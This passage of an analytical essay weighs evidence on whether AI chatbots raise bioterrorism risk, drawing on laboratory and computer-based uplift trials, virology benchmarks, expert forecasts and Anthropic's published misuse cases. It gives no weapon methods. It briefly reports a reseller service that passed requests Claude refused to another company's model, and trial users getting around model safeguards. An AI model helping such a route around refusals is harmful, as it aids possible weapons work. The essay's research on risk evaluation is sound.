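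The speed of improvement worried him most. His team also tested versions that imitated systems from several months or a year earlier, which did significantly worse. He wrote that if the team had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have judged the risk low. He told Semafor that the systems were "a lot more capable than I thought" (*AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*).

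Casagrande's warning differs from the early ones about synthetic biology. Carlson and Endy described a future they hoped for, whereas Casagrande measured products that already existed and changed his mind about them. But he measured the quality of their answers, not whether people could act on those answers. He said nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much AI would help an attacker beyond what older tools could do. AI developers were also his clients, though a firm that wanted to please them had little obvious reason to call their products dangerous.

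David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, had a similar experience while testing a chatbot for an AI company in 2025. The chatbot described a plan for an attack and answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", he told the Times. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He is well qualified to judge such a plan, but readers cannot check his assessment because he signed a confidentiality agreement and withheld the details for safety.

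Some of the people behind the earlier warnings have also joined the discussion of AI. Tom Inglesby, who helped design Dark Winter and now directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, addressed AI's promise and risks for health before a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Tom Inglesby*, 2023). Sceptics may discount what he says because of his part in Dark Winter, but that has no bearing on Casagrande's results. Concern has also spread well beyond those who gave the earlier warnings. More than 100 experts met in California in April 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues, including William Potter, a senior scholar of non-proliferation, wrote about the issue afterwards in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026).

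Gustavo Palacios, a virologist who once worked in a Defense Department laboratory, told the Times he doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus, comparing the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he was concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work in a high-security laboratory, said the main difficulty for such people is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it, and that some of the chatbot conversations he had read could help them plan that step.

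Kuhn agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that a microbe is not yet a weapon, but is more worried. She accepts that AI may help experts solve problems, but says they would still have to test its advice in the laboratory. Testing would slow them down but might not stop them. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A trained virologist already has much of the tacit laboratory knowledge whose absence mainly holds back novices, and AI could help her with the parts of an attack that her training didn't cover.

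## What tests of AI assistance have found

Officials in 2001 relied on intelligence reports, specialists' opinions and exercises such as Dark Winter to assess the bioterrorism threat. They had no experiment that compared people with and without a new technology. Researchers can test at least part of the worry about AI this way, by giving a chatbot to one group but not another and comparing what the two groups achieve.

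### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial usually starts with people of similar skill, such as students who have barely worked in a laboratory. The researchers assign them at random to two groups, because people who chose to use AI might also be keener or better with computers. Both groups can search the internet, but only one can use AI. In a careful trial, the graders do not know who had AI. The researchers also announce their main measure in advance, so they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards.

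Casagrande's tests of chatbots and the Pentagon experiment that O'Toole cited both lacked a comparison group.

Researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous microbes, and they recruit paid volunteers. Their trials can therefore measure part of an attacker's capability, but not whether anyone wants to attack.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people at most. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

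The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose supplies from a list that included useless items. The study randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group, which could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

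The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

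The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates than about their ratio. A standard calculation from the counts in the table puts the difference between 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better. So AI might have doubled a small success rate without the effect being detected, but it almost certainly did not enable a large share of these novices to finish the work.

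Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. On the cell-growing task, its members succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group's advantage on that task was significant among people who attended regularly, but this comparison excludes people who stopped attending, so the groups may no longer be comparable despite random assignment. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

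The team also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the figure is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect rather than a confirmed finding.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial, and its members would presumably welcome a finding that AI helped little. But the team registered the main measure before the trial began, and the people grading the samples did not know who had used AI, which left little room for bias.

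### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The result seemed to confirm that beginners lack tacit knowledge and that a chatbot cannot give it to them. Some of the participants' reports fit that reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. People who used AI more did no better on the cell-growing task than people who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

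The chatbots also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for a task that began with choosing the right materials and method on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 people had used the right materials with the right method, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

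If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who had a workable plan, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan carefully may also be more careful in the lab. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Bad advice and inexperience both seem to have held people back, and AI companies can correct the bad advice.

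Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but this remains a forecast, because a correct plan from a model does not show that a beginner can carry it out. Two of the organisations involved, SecureBio and RAND, study AI's biological risks professionally, but the notebook counts are specific enough for others to check.

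### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer ("in silico"). ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve both helpful and harmful ends.) Ten people without a science background worked through many questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with scientific training and programming skills usually did one longer task each, either with AI or without. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

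Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who could use the internet but not AI on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

The comparison with experts probably overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. The comparison between novices with and without AI is more reliable, although it included few people and they knew whether they had AI. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Some participants evidently ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

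### Why both results can be true

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, attributes their different results to what they measured. One tested whether people could do the laboratory work, which still depends on manual skill and familiarity with equipment. The other tested whether they could find and reason about information, which AI already does as well as experts.

That is a large part of the answer but cannot be all of it, because the notebooks show that many people in the laboratory trial also got the planning wrong. The internet alone was probably also more helpful in that trial, since the tasks used standard techniques covered by plenty of guides and videos. More than half of the internet group kept their cells growing without any AI. The computer study used questions that its designers had chosen to be difficult, so people with only a search engine had far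 more room to improve.

Errors also do more damage in a project than on a test. A model that answers 80% of test questions correctly scores well, but if a project depends on five such answers, all five will be right only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). An expert would often notice the mistakes, but Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not.

### The virology test that models passed early

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. Its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with several statements, and a person or model must pick out all the true ones to score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model published in November, gives experts' accuracy as 21.1% on the questions that need no images. People who know a good deal of virology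 can score this low, because someone who judges three statements in four correctly will get a five-statement question entirely right only about 24% of the time.

In April 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialities. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most said after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to check, and found that o3 had already matched the best team.

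The experts had also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to defeat and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

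The institute's next survey suggests that experts now put the yearly risk below 1.5%, even though AI has met the condition attached to that forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of 77 people whom the institute questioned after o3's result. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so the new one may simply have been less worried. The first panel may also have treated passing the test as a sign of a broader ability, such as guiding a beginner through the whole job, which o3 may lack.

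The second panel also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

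Specialists underestimated how well AI would answer questions about virology and then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. It is hard to explain both errors as simple alarmism. The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI. There were only 17 virologists, so this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if skilled people forget how much they once had to learn.

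Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median rose to 0.7%. These forecasters evidently consider such trials relevant, but think the risk also depends on other things.

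### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the debate gives too much weight to tacit knowledge, and that developers have underestimated the danger by assuming an attacker needs skills nobody can put into words. They propose breaking tacit knowledge into separate abilities and asking whether a model could explain each one. They judged that models available in late 2024 could already guide a motivated user.

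Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarises their paper, he had no real scientific training, learned what he needed online, and kept notes on how he dealt with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses.

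Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult technical work. But he worked with chemicals, not biological agents, and Aum Shinrikyo's chemists succeeded where its biologists failed. A single success also doesn't show how often people who try such work succeed.

The Active Site trial produced evidence for both sides. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. The task was thought to be hard for beginners because people normally learn it from a mentor. The planning errors came from bad written advice, not from a lack of knowledge that can't be written down. Both findings support Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is an unreliable defence, and Jia and colleagues reached a similar view about basic skills.

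The trial gives much less support to Brent and McKelvey's claim about what models could already do. The AI group had newer models than the ones they assessed, a stocked laboratory and some simplified tasks, yet about 95% of the group did not finish. Brent and McKelvey had assessed the models' answers without testing what novices could do with them. They could fairly reply that paid students with an eight-week limit are a poor stand-in for someone like Breivik, who could keep going until he succeeded.

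### What AI companies have seen

AI companies can see what their customers actually request, which adds to the evidence from trials in which volunteers do tasks set by researchers. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its model Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, no private company had made such evidence public before.

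All five cases involved working researchers, several with links to state institutions, and none fit the untrained loner described in most warnings. In one case, a service sold virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a request, the service passed it to another company's model. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning influenza experiments, but Anthropic's filters limited the work to its weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. In the third, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application for a user on a different family of viruses in about an hour. The last two cases involved work on venoms and toxins that the researchers described as mostly medical.

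Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. A 30-day search of activity linked to state institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Press accounts were less careful. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described "several potential plots", though it also reported that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The word "blocked" is also misleading, because although Anthropic closed the accounts it found, its filters let the grant application through and barely interfered with the work on venoms and toxins. The filters were designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and this work did not fit that description.

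Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research was linked to a secret weapons programme, and he thought it would be a leap to infer one. All the microbes involved already cause disease somewhere, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. The researchers hid their identities, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in a country where access is blocked might do the same just to use the best tools.

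The cases are better evidence about who wants this kind of help than about how much harm it could do. Even so, they are not a representative sample of those people, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples, and a search of state institutions will mostly find people who work for states. Tom Inglesby credited the company for publishing, but pointed out that it had acted voluntarily and that no US policy required developers to check their models for such dangers.

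### Current models, skilled users, long projects and intent

Both of the large 2026 studies tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best available. Anthropic says its evaluations clearly showed that its models of that time could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It can no longer say this of its current models, though that does not prove they can give such help, and the company describes its stricter safeguards as a precaution. The Active Site result therefore does not show what AI can do in late 2026. The forecasters, who had badly misjudged the first trial, expected only slow change. They predicted that in a repeat of the trial, 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

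Neither study tested trained biologists. They have less to learn from a chatbot than novices do, but they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so the help they get may be more useful. They are also the people in Anthropic's cases and the ones who worry specialists such as Kuhn. A trial of trained biologists would need to recruit enough of them and set problems they could not already solve alone.

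The laboratory trial was also shorter and simpler than a real project. Its 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. These simplifications made success easier than it would be for an attacker working alone, but the time limit made it harder. *From Protocol to Pipette* also notes that neither study covered novices who plan with AI and leave the laboratory work to trained staff or machines.

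No such trial can measure intent. Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site study, has tried to model how capability and intent combine. He multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the share whom the authorities would not stop and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. If AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%.

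The Active Site trial found nothing close to a 10-point gain, though its separate tasks were easier than making a whole virus. Even if a later trial found a gain that large, the estimate of 1% would depend on Righetti's assumption that fewer than one in a million people able to make a virus would try each year. If the true share were ten times as high, the risk would be roughly ten times as high, and researchers cannot measure that share in a trial with volunteers.

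## Whether the lesson of 2001 carries over to AI

Researchers can test how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory, but not whether anyone will want to use one for an attack. On that question people have to decide how far to trust those who warn them, and sceptics point to what happened the last time experts raised an alarm about bioterrorism. Set out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

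1. After 2001, officials and experts inflated the threat of bioterrorism.
2. They did so for reasons that critics can identify.
3. The same reasons are present in the warnings about AI.
4. The warnings about AI therefore deserve less belief than they would otherwise get.

Mauroni comes closest to making the whole argument when he applies Leitenberg's critique of 2005 to AI.

### How far the earlier alarm was wrong, and why

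The evidence supports the charge of threat inflation for the late 1990s and for the years after about 2004, but not for the months after the anthrax letters. The charge also fits Senator Frist's claim that an attack was "inevitable" better than it fits Gerald Epstein's argument that biotechnology would eventually bring biological weapons within terrorists' reach, which nobody has shown to be wrong.

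Most warnings about AI resemble Epstein's more than Frist's, because they concern what a tool will let people do rather than what a known group is planning. Failed predictions of attacks therefore count less against AI warnings than failed predictions about technology, such as the early claims that synthetic biology would soon be easy.

Mauroni sums up Leitenberg's complaints about the warnings as spurious statistics, unknowable predictions, and exaggeration of the consequences and the ease of making a weapon. These faults do not explain why people made the warnings. The history suggests several causes: officials had no threat assessment, audiences mistook the assumptions in exercises for findings, and caveats disappeared as people repeated a claim. Many of those who warned also ran programmes or research centres that stood to gain from public worry.

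True warnings can have the same background. When Anthony Fauci warned of a flu pandemic in 2005, he ran an institute that paid for influenza research. A flu pandemic came in 2009, and a much deadlier pandemic, caused by a different virus, came in 2020. Finding the same causes behind a new warning is a good reason to check it, but does not show that it is false.

### Bergen's case for a break with the past

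In September 2026 Peter Bergen, a national security analyst at the think tank New America, argued that warnings about AI are different from those made after 2001. He accepts that officials exaggerated then, and notes that the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. He adds that Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and once ruled more people than live in New York City, produced only crude chlorine bombs and weak mustard gas. In his view, the obstacles were too great for any terrorist group.

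Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower those obstacles. He cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of them a danger to people. He also cites interviews in which former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The interviews provide evidence about real terrorists, which was scarce after 2001, but they don't concern biological weapons. Bergen grants that terrorists usually prefer simpler methods. The gunman who attacked a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters.

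His strongest reason for believing the warning is that it comes from the leaders of the AI industry, not from politicians. He therefore calls the prospect a "dystopian reality rather than politicized hype."

The contrast is less sharp than he suggests. Some of the most influential warnings after 2001 came from outside politics, including those of Tara O'Toole, who then ran a research centre. The closest precedent for the AI leaders is probably the engineers who promoted synthetic biology. They too were insiders describing their own technology, and they overestimated how soon it would become easy to use. Politicians today are also not all on the alarmed side. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing".

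Bergen's argument depends on AI leaders being right about both what their systems can do and whether a terrorist could turn a system's answers into a weapon. They know what their systems can do, often before anyone else, and are more credible on that subject than a senator, but they have no special knowledge of whether a terrorist could make the weapon.

The warning Bergen relies on is more cautious than his use of it. It comes from a June 2026 open letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. Bergen quotes their statement that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory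 procedures. He leaves out the next sentence, in which they call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", though they thought the trend hard to dispute.

The letter's signatories included people who had disagreed about the earlier alarm, which supports Bergen's case better than his contrast between industry and politics does. Richard Danzig and Tom Inglesby, who had both called for stronger biodefense since the early 2000s, signed it. So did Richard Ebright, who helped organise the microbiologists' protest against biodefense funding in 2005, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI.

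The signatories agreed on screening as a remedy, but not on the size of the risk. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Drew Endy, a pioneer of synthetic biology, also signed, but in September he told the New York Times that chatbots' net effect on biosecurity risk was "modest", according to Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*.

### What AI companies gain and lose by warning

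Many critics think AI companies issue warnings because they are profitable. A system that could help someone make a weapon sounds powerful, and Honigsbaum notes that sceptics see the warnings as a marketing ploy to justify huge investments before companies sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it, preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, compared the call for a slowdown to a moat protecting the leading companies from competitors.

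The virologist Angela Rasmussen suspects that AI companies want to avoid rules, whereas Trent thinks they want rules that suit them. She wrote that the companies want people to worry about "imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody examines the safety of their products, and called this "an attempt at evading regulation". Trent and Rasmussen could both be partly right, since a company can welcome one law and resist another. But if a critic treats requesting regulation and trying to avoid it as equally good signs of bad faith, nothing the companies do would count as honest.

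It helps to consider what the people giving a warning would lose if it were acted on. The AI leaders who signed the June letter had little to lose, because the duties it proposed would fall on companies that sell DNA. Executives from several of those companies also signed, and they had more to lose. But many of the largest DNA suppliers already screen their orders, so a law would mainly impose new costs on competitors that do not.

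Other warnings have required greater sacrifices from the company making them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also called for mandatory testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and for a power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Restrictions on biology questions also annoy customers. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, complained that a company like Anthropic can decide for itself that a line of research is dangerous and "just shut it down".

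A costly warning is more believable than a free one, because someone who does not believe it has less reason to pay for it. It is hard to tell whether delaying its next model cost Anthropic money. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion from its share sale 11 days before it announced the delay, and that its shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that the delay made an expensive accident less likely, or that a model worth delaying must be very good. Amodei's reasons were also about safety in general, so the delay is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes bioterrorism in particular.

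AI companies also have reasons to play down the danger. After David Relman and other scientists told the New York Times about alarming conversations with chatbots, OpenAI and Anthropic dismissed their concerns, according to the news site Futurism. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said there was "an enormous difference" between a model that produces plausible text and one that gives people what they would need to act. That distinction is consistent with the views of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of the leading sceptics.

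An AI company may find it easier to warn about what AI will soon be able to do than to admit that a product it already sells is dangerous. Officials who warned of smallpox after 2001 did not have this conflict of interest, because they were not selling anything an attacker might use. The companies' interests are therefore a reason to discount their reassurances as well as their warnings.

### What the warnings rest on

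The clearest difference from 2001 is that people can test some of the claims about AI. No experiment in 2002 could have shown officials that they were too worried. Experiments with AI have already proved experts wrong in both directions, on the virology test and in the laboratory trial. Readers can also check Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk by changing any assumption they disagree with and recalculating, because he states each one.

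Company warnings often rest on weaker evidence than these trials. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight AI developers and found that the most common evidence was scores on publicly described sets of questions. New models quickly reach top scores on these tests, and it is unclear what that means for the danger in practice. It also quotes a developer's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", where ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a level of danger that calls for stricter safeguards.

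Being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason for precautions, but it isn't evidence of the danger. Officials could not rule out a smallpox attack in 2002 either, and some came to speak as if they had evidence that one was likely. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, justifies its work on biology by "high consequences and increasing plausibility". O'Toole and Frist made the same argument about consequences, which leaves open how likely an attack is. Tests can check only the claim about plausibility.

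Organizations are again surveying experts about biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI was already, or would be within two to three years, meaningfully increasing the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon. An expert could agree with that statement whether they believed the yearly risk had risen from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 20%. Senator Lugar's 2005 survey was more useful in this respect because he asked for probabilities.

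The sceptics are right that caveats are disappearing again. The headline of a Fortune article, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said the signatories of the June letter were warning that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons, but they had written only that there was "a real possibility" of barriers eroding. In an otherwise careful article, published by Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina gave Anthropic's five cases as examples of people "trying to use AI to do harm", although Anthropic had said it did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

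### Which obstacle might fall, and how quickly

People who raised the alarm after 2001 worried that attackers could get around the obstacles in ways such as getting help from a hostile state, hiring unemployed Soviet scientists or buying equipment available to anyone. DNA synthesis and CRISPR then gave people better tools, but neither offered a user who got stuck the advice that a chatbot can at least try to give.

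Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wrote that she signed the June letter because people can now learn from AI what once took researchers years in a laboratory. If she is right, AI can pass on some of the practical knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes people gain only by working together, and it differs in kind from the earlier technologies. But her evidence is that AI outperforms many virologists on questions about laboratory skills, which doesn't show that it can teach someone to do the work.

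Jetelina thinks physical work in a laboratory will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She considers it an open question how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge and how much from a lack of skill, equipment or time. Mauroni says that warnings tend to leave out the first and last steps, obtaining the right microbe and spreading it. The June letter does address the first step, as its signatories want the law to make the microbe harder to obtain. Strengthening that obstacle, which is one Mauroni is counting on, makes sense whether or not AI is weakening the others.

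AI is also changing much faster than biology did in the 2000s, and warnings about its use in bioterrorism already have a history. In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that people might soon misuse AI to "cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology", according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same article cites an Oxford researcher's claim that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". By April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought experts had made an "about-face" on such claims, and it concluded in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* that governments should not regulate too early.

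A year after that, OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test. The Oxford researcher had exaggerated what the chatbots of 2023 could do, but anyone who worried less in 2024 for that reason soon had an outdated view of the technology. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the speed of change over the past two years as more alarming than any single example of dangerous chatbot advice.

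Some of the sceptics' evidence goes out of date faster than the rest. The history of the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant is evidence about how people learn difficult work from one another, which probably changes slowly. Evidence that chatbots make serious mistakes may be out of date within months, so sceptics who rely on it have to keep checking that the latest systems still make those mistakes.

### Believing a warning less does not make the danger smaller

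If all three premises were true, people should give the warnings less weight. It would not follow that the danger itself is small, as a worked example shows.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain danger is real. She then hears a warning from a person who is quick to raise the alarm. He warns 90% of the time when a danger is real, and 60% of the time when it is not. Of 1,000 such dangers, 20 are real, and he warns about 18 of them. The other 980 are not real, and he warns about 588 of those. He gives 606 warnings in all, and 18 of them are correct:

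18 ÷ 606 ≈ 0.03

His warning should raise her estimate from 2% to about 3%. The table shows how the result changes with the number of false alarms the person gives.

| Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Her estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2% |
| 90% | 60% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 1% | 65% |

Even the worst record in the table leaves her estimate at 2%, where it started, because it makes the warning uninformative. A warning would be evidence of safety, and so lower her estimate, only if the person warned more often when there was no danger than when there was one, and nobody accuses AI leaders or biosecurity experts of that. The warner's record does not show whether 2% was the right starting point.

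She would learn more from his silence than from his warning. He stays silent about only two of the 20 real dangers and 392 of the others, so if he did not warn her, her estimate should fall to about 0.5%.

Adding more people helps only if they judge independently. If ten people with the same habits reached their conclusions separately and all warned, her estimate should rise to about 54%. But if the ten have read the same test results and signed the same letter, their warnings count for closer to one than to ten. The same is true of sceptics' judgments when they all rely on evidence from the same few Soviet weapons plants.

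Evidence she can check for herself matters much more than the record of the person who warned her. Suppose a well-run trial produces a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That result should raise her estimate from 2% to 17% if she had ignored the warning, or from 3% to 23% if she had given it the small weight it deserved.

### A newcomer and a shepherd

The chatbot tests that Rocco Casagrande described in 2023 would have had the same results if nobody had warned about bioterrorism in the 2000s and a company with no history in the field had published them. Someone who would take the results seriously from that company shouldn't dismiss them from Casagrande just because a different person, O'Toole, exaggerated in 2005.

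The record from 2001 should count, however, when a speaker says that an attack is inevitable and gives no evidence. Listeners then have only her judgement to go on, so it matters whether she said the same thing 20 years ago. The record should still count mainly against the people who made the earlier warnings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2005, so their own record starts with later claims, such as Amodei's testimony in 2023.

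The story of the shepherd who cried wolf is a useful test of the rest of the argument. After he raises several false alarms, the villagers stop coming, and then a wolf eats the sheep. The usual moral is about the shepherd's honesty, but the villagers also have to decide what to believe. They are right to think they can learn very little from his cry, but they would be wrong to conclude from his false alarms that there are no wolves, because the number of wolves does not depend on how often he lies.

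Evidence about the threat itself is a better guide to the risk of bioterrorism than the record of past warnings. The years without a mass-casualty biological attack suggest that such attacks are rare, whether or not anyone warned of them, though they are weak evidence about small yearly risks. A trial in which AI helped many novices succeed at its tasks would be reason to worry more, even if the people giving warnings were no more reliable than before.

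If AI-assisted biological attacks are rare and preparing for them takes great effort, ignoring an unreliable source of warnings may be sensible most of the time, even if it eventually ends badly. An attack would therefore not by itself prove that ignoring the warnings was a mistake. Policymakers would do better to find an easy way to check for the danger themselves.

### Which parts of the lesson to keep

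The argument from 2001 is a good reason to give little weight to unsupported claims that an attack is coming, but not to dismiss test results. It does not show how large the risk is.

The demand for evidence about the whole process carries over well to AI. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests asking which stage of the work any new technology speeds up, whether the benefit extends beyond that stage, what new complications it brings, and whether people need expertise to use it. Analysts should ask the same questions about reassuring evidence. For example, a trial in which beginners struggle with basic laboratory tasks does not show that AI is useless to a trained virologist.

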